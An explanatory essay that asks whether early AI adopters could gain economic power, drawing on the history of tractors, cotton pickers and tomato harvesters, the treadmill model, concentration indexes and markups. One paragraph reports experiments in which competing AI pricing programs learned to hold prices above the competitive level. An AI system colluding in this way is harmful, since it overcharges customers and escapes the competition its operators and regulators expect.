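# Could uneven AI adoption concentrate economic power among early-adopting firms?

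## What the comparison with farming claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, came into wide public use in late 2022, and firms have since adopted it at very different speeds. Early adopters are firms that take up a new technology before most of their rivals, and laggards are firms that take it up late or never. Economists and competition authorities want to know whether early adopters of AI will grow at the laggards' expense, and whether that growth would give them power over the prices everyone else pays.

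Farming offers a familiar precedent. Between 1910 and 1960, tractors spread across the United States, many farms disappeared, and the remaining farms took over their land. Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, uses the tractor to make a point about speed, placing AI in its "Wheat Belt stage". Early tractors suited wheat growers, and corn growers adopted them some two decades later, once a cheap and versatile model was on sale. Rinehart expects AI to transform companies only after they reorganise their work around it. That leaves open what happens to companies that are slow to reorganise.

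Opinions differ on which firms AI benefits most. Carolyn Rogers, senior deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, warned early in 2026 that gains confined to big firms would be unlikely to spread through the economy, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of Canada Deputy Governor Says Economy Needs Small Business AI*. PYMNTS had reported in 2025 that small American businesses were adopting AI to compete with large ones. Both views are plausible, since AI could most help firms that already have scale, data and experienced managers, or it could let small firms do what only large ones could do before.

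### Four claims from the farm record

Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of farm research (AKST stands for agricultural knowledge, science and technology), describes the steps by which farms merged. Its account is based on the treadmill model, which the economist Willard Cochrane set out in 1958. In this model, early adopters profit, wider adoption lowers the price, and farms that lag behind must adopt or leave farming. Applying this pattern to AI involves four claims, and evidence could refute any one of them without refuting the others.

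In the comparison with farming, large producers adopt first because part of the cost of a tractor or an AI system is fixed, while the saving grows with output. The technology pays for itself above a break-even size, which is the fixed cost divided by the saving per unit. If a system for answering customers costs $300,000 to install and saves $3 per call, the break-even size is 100,000 calls. A company with a million calls would gain $2.7 million, while a shop with 5,000 calls would lose $285,000. Cochrane's treadmill would work just as well if the early adopters were small, but if they were large, the technology would favour firms that are already big.

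Testing the comparison with farming requires a measure of adoption, and two measures can give very different results. The adoption rate is the share of firms that use a technology. The employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employers use it. Suppose an industry has one firm with 910 workers and nine firms with ten workers each, and only the big firm uses AI. The adoption rate is 10 percent and the employment-weighted rate is 91 percent. An employment-weighted rate far above the adoption rate is a sign that big firms are ahead.

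Early adopters earn extra profit, which the Weltagrarbericht chapter calls a windfall. If a crop sells for $10 a bushel and costs $9 to grow, a farmer whose new machine cuts the cost to $7 earns $3 a bushel while the neighbours earn $1. The price stays at $10 because most of the crop still comes from farms with the old cost. The same windfall is hard to identify among users of AI because well-run firms tend to be both more profitable and quicker to adopt. Higher profit among adopters therefore proves little unless a study shows that it came after adoption and because of it.

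As more farmers buy the machine, total output rises and the price falls to, say, $8. Adopters are back to earning $1 a bushel, and a laggard whose cost is still $9 loses $1 on every bushel. How far the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. Demand is inelastic when the quantity changes by less than one percent, as it does for most food. For buyers to take 10 percent more, the price must drop by about 20 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, but only about 5 percent at an elasticity of 2. So laggards should lose less in industries where customers buy much more of a service once it gets cheaper.

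Finally, the laggards' assets and customers pass to the adopters. A farm's main asset is land, which stays where it is when the farmer leaves, and a neighbour who wants to expand needs that land. An accounting practice or a software company can grow by hiring people and finding new clients, whether or not a competitor closes. Its growth resembles one farm taking over another's fields only when it comes from rivals' sales, known as business stealing, rather than from new demand.

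### Size, concentration and market power

"Economic power" can refer to firm size, concentration or market power, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. A firm is large if it has many workers or high sales, and production consolidates when it moves into fewer, larger firms. An industry is concentrated if its largest firms hold a high share of its sales. A firm has market power if it can hold its price above the competitive level.

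The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) defines as the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It approaches zero in a market of many small firms of similar size and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. Four firms with 25 percent each give 2,500. If one of them grows to 40 percent and the other three fall to 20 percent each, the index rises to 2,800 (1,600 plus three times 400). American competition agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800, so this market was highly concentrated from the start. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. A firm that adds 300 points by winning customers does not trigger this presumption.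 Some studies use shares between zero and one instead of percentages, as ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024) describes. On that scale, the index in this example rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

The common measure of market power is the markup, the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. *Markups and Markdowns* (Syverson, 2024) gives a firm's most profitable markup as η / (η − 1), where η is the size of the price elasticity of demand the firm faces, given what its rivals do. A firm that faces an elasticity of 5 charges 1.25 times the cost of the extra unit, and one that faces an elasticity of 2 charges twice that cost. Under perfect competition, buyers leave any seller who charges more than the going price, so the elasticity is infinite and the markup is exactly one.

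The four-firm example shows how these measures can move in different directions. Suppose the firms compete as in Augustin Cournot's textbook model, where each chooses how much to produce. Assume also that the elasticity of demand in the whole market is one. In this model, the elasticity a firm faces equals the market's elasticity divided by the firm's share. All four firms start with the same cost, and then one adopts a technology that cuts its cost by a quarter.

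| | Before | After one firm adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter's cost of one more unit | $75 | $56.25 |
| Each rival's cost of one more unit | $75 | $75 |
| Market price | $100 | $93.75 |
| Adopter's market share | 25% | 40% |
| Each rival's market share | 25% | 20% |
| HHI | 2,500 | 2,800 |
| Adopter's markup | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Each rival's markup | 1.33 | 1.25 |

Concentration has risen and the adopter has more market power than before, yet customers pay about 6 percent less. If the industry sold 100 units at the start, it now sells about 107. The adopter sells about 18 more units, of which 11 come from rivals (business stealing) and 7 from new demand. An observer who saw only the HHI could not distinguish this outcome from one in which the leading firm grew strong enough to raise prices. Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*, similarly argues that rising concentration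 across American industry can be a sign of growing market power or of tougher competition, in which efficient firms win customers from weaker ones.

Farming is the extreme case of growth without market power. If 10,000 farms of equal size each have 0.01 percent of the market, their HHI is 1. If half of them leave and the rest take over the land, every surviving farm doubles in size and the HHI rises to 2. Even if 99 farms in every 100 disappeared, the remaining 100 would have an HHI of 100, a tenth of the level at which the agencies begin to call a market moderately concentrated. None of the original farms can set a price either. In Cournot's model, with a market elasticity of 0.5, each farm faces a demand elasticity of 5,000 and charges 1.0002 times its marginal cost. Demand for one farmer's wheat is almost perfectly elastic even though demand for food as a whole is inelastic, which is why,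 in the Weltagrarbericht account, farmers cannot keep the gains from their own innovations.

A firm can also have a high markup without making any pure profit. If it has fixed costs, it cannot recover them by selling every unit at the cost of producing one more. Suppose its average cost is $10, the next unit costs $8 to produce, and it sells at $10. Its markup is 1.25 and its pure profit is zero. If AI replaces hourly labour with a system that is expensive to install and cheap to run, markups could rise for this reason alone, which is why Syverson ties the markup to both profit and economies of scale.

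Market power can also change while every firm stays the same size. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys experiments in which independent pricing programs, set to compete repeatedly, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. It also describes how AI agents that shop for customers could have the opposite effect, because they could compare offers with little effort and make it harder for a seller to overcharge. Neither effect depends on laggards leaving the industry, so neither is part of the farm pattern, but both affect the prices one would use to judge that pattern.

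### Why AI might favour large firms or small ones

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, gathered the arguments on both sides for a meeting of competition authorities in December 2025. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) covers firms that use AI in their own business, rather than the few that build the underlying models.

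AI could help small firms compete by reducing the staff they need. A new company used to need people for customer support, marketing, compliance and forecasting before it could compete with established firms. If AI does part of that work, it lowers the minimum efficient scale, which is the smallest output at which a firm can reach the lowest cost per unit. The OECD gives the example of a young software company that can release a first product with a handful of engineers. Small firms can also rent AI systems that they could not build themselves. A start-up that sells financial analysis can connect another company's model to its product so that clients can ask it questions in ordinary language, and lenders in Africa use AI to judge borrowers by their phone and transaction records where no formal credit history exists. In the earlier example, if renting reduces the cost of setting up the customer-service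 system from $300,000 to $3,000, the break-even size drops from 100,000 calls to 1,000, and the shop with 5,000 calls should adopt as well.

A firm that rents a model still has to pay to put its data in order, connect the tool to old systems, train its staff and guard against security failures. A large firm spreads these costs over more sales. In high-volume customer support, the OECD quotes a cost of $0.25 to $0.50 for each exchange that an AI agent handles, against $3 to $6 for a human, with a significant initial outlay. Those figures come from a company that sells such agents and may overstate the saving, but the argument does not depend on the exact amounts. The two sides perhaps disagree most about how much of the cost of adoption remains fixed after a firm has rented its model.

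Data can also keep newcomers from catching up. Banks, hospitals and large retailers have long records of their dealings with customers, which they can use to fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes. A newcomer has no such records. However, the OECD cites the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that many of the data sources used to train AI models have substitutes. Their argument is stronger for general text than for a bank's knowledge of its own borrowers. Small firms also depend on terms set by a few model suppliers, some of which may compete with them. But if every firm can rent much the same tool on similar terms, the tool gives no firm a lasting lead, and the early adopters' windfall should be short.

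McElheran et al. (2025), who study AI in industry, trace the question of which firms lead in new technology back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Large, established firms have economies of scale and better-developed ways of organising work, but changing those ways costs them more than it costs an adaptable newcomer because they have more existing procedures to rewrite.

AI may also change how large a firm can usefully become. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if software takes over routine supervision and reporting, each manager can oversee more people and information reaches the top with less distortion, so bigger companies become workable. But the same software makes it cheaper to buy services from outside, which favours smaller companies that contract with one another. The paper therefore predicts larger firms where the knowledge needed to do the work is stable, as in logistics,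 manufacturing and routine transaction processing, but no uniform trend across the economy.

The OECD reached a similarly conditional view on thin evidence. It drew many of its examples from press reports and described them as illustrative, and it found that comprehensive data on how many firms enter and leave these markets remained limited. Those data would show whether lagging firms are leaving, as the farms that sold up did.

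## 1910 to 1960: tractors spread and farms merged

Regular censuses of American farms and their land, horses and tractors let historians follow the change over half a century. In 1920, 3.6 percent of farms had a tractor. By 1959, 72 percent did, and the average farm was about twice as large as in 1910. It is harder to establish whether tractors caused that growth, and whether the farms that grew had bought tractors early.

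### From wheat fields to corn fields

Steam power reached farms before petrol engines did, but it changed them little. Inventors developed steam engines for ploughing in the 1830s, yet in 1900 manufacturers still sold only a few thousand steam tractors a year in the United States, according to the economist David Deming in *What steam power and generative AI have in common*. The early machines weighed over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and cost too much for a small farm. Steam could also drive a thresher, but farmers who bought one saved little because they still had to feed horses to pull it into the field.

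Petrol tractors became smaller in the 1910s. Henry Ford's Fordson, which went on sale in 1917, weighed a few thousand pounds and cost under $1,000, and by 1923 it had 77 percent of the American market. It did not suit all farms, although Deming calls it a general-purpose machine. It could plough and pull grain harvesters, but corn farmers also had to weed between the rows while the plants were standing, and the Fordson sat too low to pass over them.

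Gross (2017), *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, quotes a 1922 study that found tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing common grains but only 38 percent in row crops. A corn farm with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining work. Five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor, so buying one saved almost nothing.

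International Harvester, a maker of farm equipment, solved the problem with the Farmall, which it introduced in 1924 and produced commercially from 1925. The tractor had high clearance, adjustable wheels and a rotating shaft that transferred engine power to the equipment behind it. Ford had no such project, and International Harvester nearly ended its own in 1921, when executives voted to withdraw the funding and only special money from the company's president kept it going.

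Gross uses this history to separate the scale of a technology's diffusion (the number of users among those it already works for) from its scope (the range of things it can be used for). Most economic research explains scale through fixed costs, credit or information. Gross compared about a thousand Midwestern counties and found that scope mattered a great deal. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of a county's farmland in wheat was associated with an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth in the share of farms with a tractor, while the amount of land in corn made no difference. In the 1930s, once general-purpose tractors were on sale, the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. This pattern remained after controlling for farm size, credit, distance from dealers and federal relief.

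The lag was therefore about ten years, shorter than the two decades Rinehart gives for corn growers. It had little to do with how well corn growers ran their farms. Similarly, some firms that seem slow to adopt AI may be waiting for a version that can do their kind of work.

### Why horses lasted so long

Most American farms with tractors in 1940 still kept horses or mules. That year, 18.6 percent of all farms had both, and only 4.5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) explains this partly by the tractor's technical limits. Tractors took over one task at a time, as rubber tyres made them useful for hauling and better hitches made them useful for towing. Most farms could not do without horses until the early 1940s.

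The economic reason is that horses were durable capital whose price could fall. Breeders could not quickly reduce the number of horses already alive, so when farmers wanted fewer, the price fell. After adjusting for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half its 1915 value. Tractors also raised the supply of crops, which lowered the price of horse feed. The spread of tractors thus made horses cheaper to buy and keep, and studies that compared the cost of the two found little difference.

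Farmers in the South had the most to gain from cheap horses. Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to southern markets. In 1925, only 1.3 percent of farms in the East South Central states, which include Mississippi and Alabama, had a tractor, and horse prices there had halved in five years.

Olmstead and Rhode argue that a better sign of the change was what people did when they needed new power. They compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they call "Dobbin's q", a play on the name of a similar ratio in finance. If a grown horse sells for $100 and costs $130 to raise, the ratio is 0.77 and a breeder loses money on every colt. They estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio cut the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9 percent. Breeders responded quickly, and by the mid-1920s horses usually made up only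 15 to 30 percent of the new power farms acquired each year, although fewer than one farm in ten had a tractor.

The timing of the change depends on the measure, as the figures that Olmstead and Rhode compiled show.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959 (farms), 1960 (horsepower) | 72.3% | 97% |

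Larger farms bought tractors first, and one tractor supplied more power than several horses. By 1940 most farm power came from tractors, although more than three farms in four did not own one. The gap between the columns resembles the gap between the share of firms using AI and the employment-weighted share.

Deming draws a different lesson for AI. He compares generative AI in office work with steam power in farming, a promising technology that was too costly and unreliable to transform the work until further inventions arrived. Experiments with ChatGPT had found gains of 20 to 25 percent on particular tasks, while output per hour in American farming rose by about 300 percent between 1930 and 1960. Comparing these gains is uneven, because the first are one tool's effects on single tasks and the second covers three decades of change across an industry. The experiments also tested early chatbots.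 A small advantage at the start does not rule out a large change later, since the measured cost advantage of tractors was small while breeders were already giving up on horses.

### The size at which a tractor paid

Economists have often used break-even farm size to explain why large farms bought tractors first. If a tractor costs $600 a year to own and saves $3 an acre compared with horses, it saves money only on farms larger than 200 acres. A farmer with 100 acres would lose $300 a year.

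A small farmer could get round this by buying the machine and also working for neighbours, or by hiring a neighbour who had one. If neighbours paid $2 an acre on top of the running costs, 150 acres of such work would bring in $300, and an owner with 100 acres would break even. The neighbours would save $1 an acre without having to buy a machine. Both arrangements were common. Between 1905 and 1909, about 44 percent of the ploughing done by petrol tractors in the western United States and Canada was contract work. In surveys from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire, and owners with small farms were much more likely to offer it.

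Larger farms kept an advantage even when smaller farms could hire machines. In the example, a farmer with 400 acres pays $1.50 an acre to own the machine and keeps $1.50 of the saving, while neighbours who hire keep $1. The National Research Council's *Publicly Funded Agricultural Research and the Changing Structure of U.S. Agriculture* (2002) also states that farmers who own machines generally have lower costs per unit than those who rent them, and that owners have a reason to add land to use the machine fully.

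The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, contrasts bulky innovations such as tractors with divisible ones such as seed. A farmer can buy seed for five acres or five thousand, and the gain per acre is often the same. But learning to use a divisible innovation well takes a small farm as much time as a large one. The council cites a 1988 analysis by Richard Just and David Zilberman, who concluded that mid-sized farms gain most from divisible innovations. The smallest farms gain too little to make up for the time spent learning, and the largest may hold back because of the risk. A firm of any size can likewise rent as much use of an AI model as it needs, but the work of fitting the model to the firm does not shrink in proportion to the firm's size.

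The break-even calculation does a poor job of explaining what farmers did. Sally Clarke put the break-even size for the Corn Belt in 1929 at 100 acres, yet only about half of the farms above that size had a tractor. She blamed a lack of credit. Gross doubts this, because farmers in the Dakotas bought tractors in the 1920s despite waves of foreclosures, and about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930, when only 25 percent had a tractor. A simpler explanation is that early tractors were unsuitable for corn.

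Olmstead and Rhode add that economists never agreed on which technology had the higher fixed cost. A tractor is expensive to buy, but horses must be fed whether or not they work. They also note that a tractor could be worth buying even if it cost more per acre, because it let a family work more land in the short ploughing season. Suppose a family can work 100 acres with horses at a profit of $5 an acre, or 160 acres with a tractor at $4. The tractor raises its income from $500 to $640, provided it can find the extra 60 acres. Such a farmer had a strong reason to look for land.

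### How much farms grew

Deming writes that between 1930 and 1960 the number of farms fell from more than 6.5 million to just over 3 million, and farming's share of American employment fell from 20 percent to 6 percent. The number of horses and mules fell from nearly 20 million to less than 3 million. He also writes that the average farm nearly tripled in size while total farmland stayed the same.

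These figures are inconsistent, because halving the number of farms on the same land would double their average size, not nearly triple it. Using census and Department of Agriculture data, Olmstead and Rhode put the average farm at 297 acres in 1960, and their estimates imply about 140 acres in 1910. If the average had nearly tripled after 1930, it would have been around 100 acres that year, far below the 1910 level. Their employment figures also imply about 3.9 million farms in 1960, so the number of farms fell by closer to 40 percent than half after 1930. It is more accurate to say that the average farm doubled in size over most of the period from 1910 to 1960.

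Farms did not hire more people as they grew. The number of workers per farm, including the family, was 2.1 in 1910 and 1.8 in 1960. A typical farm remained a family business that worked more land with more machinery. Because the number of workers per farm changed little, Olmstead and Rhode use it to estimate the tractor's effect on the number of farms. They calculate that by 1960 tractors saved labour equal to about 1.72 million workers. At 1.8 workers per farm, there would have been 956,000 more farms without the tractor, and the average farm would have had 239 acres instead of 297.

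By this estimate, the tractor accounts for about 37 percent of the growth in farm size since 1910. Olmstead and Rhode call the calculation crude and treat it as a lower bound, because it credits tractors with none of the labour saved in harvesting after 1944, although many harvest machines depended on tractors. It also assumes that farms would have kept the same number of workers in any case. Even with generous allowances, much of the merging probably had other causes, including better-paid work in the cities.

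### Who took over the land

Surveys from the early years of the tractor are the most direct evidence that adopters absorbed other farms. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who said their tractors were profitable had increased the land they farmed, by an average of about 120 acres. In North and South Dakota, 44 percent of adopters had added land, by an average of 139 acres. The average expansion was almost as large as the average American farm in 1910. These farmers were early adopters, because in 1920 no more than about 8 percent of farms in any region had a tractor.

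However, the figures do not show who, if anyone, had farmed the land that adopters added. Some of it was rented, and the previous tenant may have been leaving for unrelated reasons. Gross also notes that farmland grew by 12 percent in North Dakota's counties and 8 percent in South Dakota's between 1925 and 1930, so an adopter there could expand without replacing anyone. The Illinois result is more persuasive because the amount of farmland there was stable. But the surveys do not show how many farmers without tractors expanded in the same years, and most adopters in both places added no land.

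Olmstead and Rhode used data from 48 states between 1920 and 1959 to try to determine whether larger farms led to tractor adoption or tractors led to larger farms. Their method relies on factors that should directly affect only one of the two, such as tractor and fuel costs for adoption, and land rents for farm size. They found effects in both directions. Ten percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor (farms with one divided by farms without) by about 8 percent, and ten percent higher odds raised cropland per farm by about 2 percent.

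Their estimate of the tractor's effect on farm size deserves caution. Applied to the whole spread of tractors, it implies that cropland per farm nearly tripled between 1920 and 1960, but the actual increase was about half. Either other forces limited the growth of farms, or the estimate is too high. State-level data also cannot show whether the farms that expanded were the ones with tractors.

The timing also makes it harder to argue that early adopters pushed laggards out. The large fall in the farm population came after 1940. Gross reports that the population dropped by about 20 percent during the Second World War and did not recover, and suggests that the shortage of workers then led lagging counties to buy tractors. Many people left for work elsewhere, and the farmers who took over their land in the 1940s and 1950s could have bought their first tractor only a few years before. Early adopters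 had a head start in enlarging their farms, but the evidence does not establish that they ended up with most of the land.

Tractor manufacturing became concentrated, while farming remained unconcentrated. There were 186 tractor manufacturers in 1921. In January 1922, during a farm slump, Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395, and about two-thirds of the manufacturers had left the business by 1924. International Harvester quickly overtook Ford with the Farmall, and Ford stopped production in 1928. By 1929 International Harvester had 60 percent of the market for wheeled tractors and John Deere had 21 percent. Those two shares alone imply an HHI above 4,000. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that the manufacturers then competed less on price. Tractor prices barely moved between 1929 and 1933 while other prices fell, which made tractors more expensive in real terms and slowed their spread.

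### Cotton tenants left before the machine arrived

In the cotton South, farms merged before the mechanical cotton picker, which people expected to cause the mergers, was on the market. Most cotton farmers there were tenants, many of them sharecroppers who worked a landowner's fields for part of the crop. In 1933 a machine built by the brothers John and Mack Rust picked five bales in a day, while a person needed about 15 days to pick one. Newspapers predicted that it would put hundreds of thousands of people out of work. But the Rusts went bankrupt, and International Harvester did not begin mass-producing its own picker until 1949.

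Yet, as Matthews notes in *Rust and Boll*, tenants' share of cropland in the Mississippi Delta had already fallen from 81.9 percent in 1930 to 58.2 percent in 1940. Federal policy caused much of this decline. The government paid landowners to grow less cotton, starting with 10.5 million acres that they ploughed under in 1933. Landowners then needed fewer tenants and rarely shared the money with them. Matthews cites an estimate by the economic historians Briggs Depew, Price Fishback and Paul Rhode that a 10 percent increase in these payments reduced the number of sharecroppers by 1.4 to 1.9 percent.

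International Harvester's analysts calculated that a mechanical cotton picker saved money only when hand-picking cost more than about $2.50 per 100 pounds. In the late 1930s it cost about 60 cents, so even a reliable machine would have been a poor investment. Wartime factories then drew workers away, and the rate in Mississippi rose from 57 cents in 1940 to $2.80 in 1948. Machines picked none of Louisiana's cotton in 1948 and almost all of it by 1972.

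Delta landowners ended their arrangements with tenants and combined the land into larger tracts, workers moved away, and cotton pickers came afterwards. In the usual account of mechanisation, the machine comes first. The land did not pass from late adopters to early ones, because the landowners had owned it all along. Someone comparing Delta farms in 1930 and 1960 could easily credit the cotton picker with changes that had started without it.

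### The tomato harvester and California's growers

California's growers of tomatoes for canning and ketchup mechanized much faster. They had relied on Mexican workers who came under a government agreement, the Bracero Program. When the program ended in 1964, growers turned to a harvesting machine that engineers at the University of California, Davis, had developed with a manufacturer, along with a tomato tough enough to be picked by machine. Machines picked 0.5 percent of California's crop in 1961, 20 percent in 1965, 70 percent in 1966 and 99.9 percent in 1970, according to *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), a history of the machine by The Henry Ford museum.

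One tomato harvester could cover about 100 acres in a season, according to the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Processing Tomato Production*. It was therefore often no cheaper than picking by hand on the small family farms of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic states. Production moved west, and California's share of the national crop rose from 48 percent in the early 1950s to over 83 percent in the late 1970s. Some growers therefore lost sales to competitors thousands of miles away, who did not take over their land.

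According to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016), the average California farm that grew these tomatoes had 91 acres of them in 1956 and 362 in 1976. The Henry Ford states that the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82 percent by 1971. If that figure refers to California, it is hard to reconcile with the others. With 82 percent fewer growers and four times the average acreage, the state would have had 28 percent less land in tomatoes. But its output rose from about 1.6 million tons a year in the early 1950s to about 5.8 million in the late 1970s, so each acre would have had to produce five times as much. The dates do not match exactly, but the differences between them are too small to explain the discrepancy. Many growers left, but probably far fewer than 82 percent.

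Their departure became a political issue. In 1979 activists sued the University of California, arguing that it had used federal money meant to support family farms for research that harmed them. They won at first but lost on appeal after ten years, according to UC Davis. In the meantime, the university opened a centre for small farms.

Growers who stayed did not gain control over prices. They sold to a few large canners, and by 1980 four companies processed 72 percent of the tomatoes. By then, about 70 percent of California's growers had joined an association that bargained with the canners for them. Brandt and French (1981), in *An Analysis of Economic Relationships and Projected Adjustments*, modeled the industry to estimate what would have happened if hand-picking had continued. They concluded that the harvester made consumer prices 5 to 15 percent lower than they would otherwise have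 been. It also reduced total employment, they found, although canneries hired more workers to handle the larger crop. They expected most of the savings from further improvements to reach consumers as lower prices.

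## 1958 to 1996: the treadmill model of new technology

California's tomato growers bought a machine whose savings went partly to shoppers. Farmers have often adopted technology on such terms, and Willard Cochrane tried to explain why in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958). President Kennedy told Cochrane that he had chosen him as chief agricultural economist because of the book, according to Richard Levins's *An Essay on Farm Income* (2001). Levins, an economist at the University of Minnesota, worked with Cochrane on a revised version of the theory.

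### How one turn of the treadmill works

The windfall goes first to a farmer Cochrane called "Mr. Early Bird", whose costs fall before the price does. The National Research Council adds that early adopters also have more to sell while the price still reflects what everyone else can produce. Once the price begins to fall, the average farmer adopts just to keep the same income.

The windfall can last for years. Hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began planting in the 1930s, is the classic case of a technology that spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. According to Teigen (1988), *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, a report for the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), hybrids' share of corn land grew fastest about ten years after their introduction.

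Suppose 100 farms each grow 100 units of a crop. A unit sells for $10 and costs $9 to grow, so every farm earns $100. A new method lets a farm grow 120 units on the same land at $7 each. The first farm to use it adds only 20 units to a supply of 10,000, so the price barely changes and the farm earns about $3 on each of its 120 units, or $360.

If nearly every farm adopts, output rises by about 20 percent, to 1.2 times its old level. If the price elasticity of demand is the same at every price, the new price is $10 / 1.2^(1/e), where e is the absolute value of the elasticity. At an elasticity of -0.5, the price falls to $10 / 1.2², or $6.94. At an elasticity of -2, it falls to $10 / √1.2, or $9.13.

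| Farms using the new method | Price at elasticity -0.5 | Adopter earns | Laggard earns | Price at elasticity -2 | Adopter earns | Laggard earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $9.07 | $248 | $7 | $9.76 | $331 | $76 |
| 50 | $8.26 | $152 | -$74 | $9.53 | $304 | $53 |
| 75 | $7.56 | $67 | -$144 | $9.33 | $279 | $33 |
| Nearly all | $6.94 | -$7 | -$206 | $9.13 | $255 | $13 |

With inelastic demand, a farm that keeps the old method starts to lose money once 28 of the 100 farms have switched. After 65 have switched, even the adopters earn less than the $100 they made before the new method existed. Adopting still makes sense for the last farm, because it cuts the farm's loss from about $206 to about $7. Once all the farms have switched, buyers pay about $83,000 for 12,000 units, compared with $100,000 for 10,000 before.

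With elastic demand, adopters more than double their original income and the laggard survives on a much smaller one. Many industries fall between these two cases. In this example, adopters earn more than they did originally if the elasticity is above about 0.75 in size, but a laggard makes a loss unless it is above about 1.7. Laggards can therefore fail even in an industry where customers respond strongly to lower prices, and the adopters' gains would last in such an industry.

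Farm closures raise the price only if output falls. If six of the 100 farms closed and their land went idle, the price would recover to about $7.86 and each remaining adopter would earn about $103. If neighbours took over the land and used the new method on it, output would stay at 12,000 units and the price at $6.94. The enlarged farms would need even lower costs, or lower rents, to make a profit.

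### What the model assumes

The farmers in Cochrane's model sell identical products, so when the price falls, it falls for all of them. A law firm or restaurant with loyal customers could keep its old methods and prices for longer.

Farmers are also too numerous for any one of them to affect the price. If all 100 farms in the example refused the new method, each would keep earning $100 instead of losing $7. But any farm that adopted it alone would earn $360. Levins considers this competition the root cause of low farm income and proposes that farmers decide together whether to adopt a technology, after weighing its long-run effects. Large companies can already restrain themselves to some degree. Levins recalls that Henry Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's agriculture secretary, wanted farmers to limit their output, as United States Steel did when prices fell. In an industry with a few big firms,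 adopters may likewise stop expanding before the price has fallen far, and keep more of the savings.

Supply must also grow faster than demand. CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005), a paper from a Canadian policy institute, distinguishes the one-season price drop after an excellent harvest from the long decline in farm prices. The long decline happens because higher productivity and additional acreage usually add more to supply than growing demand can absorb. It continues only if new methods keep arriving. A single invention would lower prices once, and the farmers who remained could then return to roughly their old incomes.

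The treadmill model does little to explain why some farmers adopt technology late. In *King and Cochrane*, Hutchins and De Marinis (2025) combine the model with Martin Luther King Jr.'s criticism of farm policy. Black farmers fell from 14 percent of American farm operators in 1920 to 4 percent in 1969, and Hutchins and De Marinis argue that policies on land, education and financial assistance worsened their position. A farmer who understands a new machine may still adopt it late for lack of a loan.

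### When the gain goes into land

In the 1958 version of the theory, consumers receive the benefit as cheaper food. Cochrane later concluded that government could not protect farmers' incomes by supporting prices, because farmers would bid up the price of land. This idea already appears in a 1965 summary that Teigen quotes, in which Cochrane wrote that falling product prices, rising land prices or both would eventually wipe out the gains. Levins and Cochrane returned to it in 1996 in *The Treadmill Revisited*.

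Suppose the government holds the price at $10 in the earlier example and each farm has 100 acres. An adopter now earns $3.60 an acre instead of $1. A farmer who is content with the original $1 can offer up to $2.60 an acre in extra rent. If enough farmers want more land, rents rise by that amount, the adopter earns $100 again, and the landowner collects an additional $260 from each farm. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the extra rent adds $52 to the price of an acre.

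Even with the price support, a tenant who keeps using the old method goes from earning $1 an acre to losing $1.60 when the rent rises. A laggard who owns the land gains instead, because letting it to an adopter brings in $260 more than before, while farming it the old way earns $100. Both stop farming, and adopters take over their fields.

Levins explains the bidding with a field of corn that brings in $300 an acre and costs $200 to farm, which leaves $100 for the farmer and the landlord to divide. One farmer offers $10 in rent, another offers $20, and the bidding continues until someone agrees to pay $80 and keep $20. Levins attributes the landlord's advantage to the supply of land, which, unlike the supply of tractors, does not grow when prices rise.

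Herdt and Cochrane (1966), in *Farm Land Prices and Farm Technological Advance*, tested the idea with a model of supply and demand for farmland. Job opportunities outside farming and the returns on other investments affected how much land its owners would sell. Expected income, which technology raised, affected how much buyers would pay. They concluded that landowners, rather than farm operators, benefit from technological advance.

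The statistical support for this conclusion has not held up well. Espel's 1981 thesis on land values, *A Conversation Between Buyers and Sellers of Land*, reports that Pope and colleagues re-estimated the model in 1979 with data from 1946 to 1972. Some effects changed direction, others lost statistical significance and the model became less accurate. Three other land price models from the 1960s and 1970s had similar problems, although one kept much of its accuracy. Espel also notes that Herdt and Cochrane assumed continuing price supports without limits on production, while in several later years the government made farmers restrict production to qualify.

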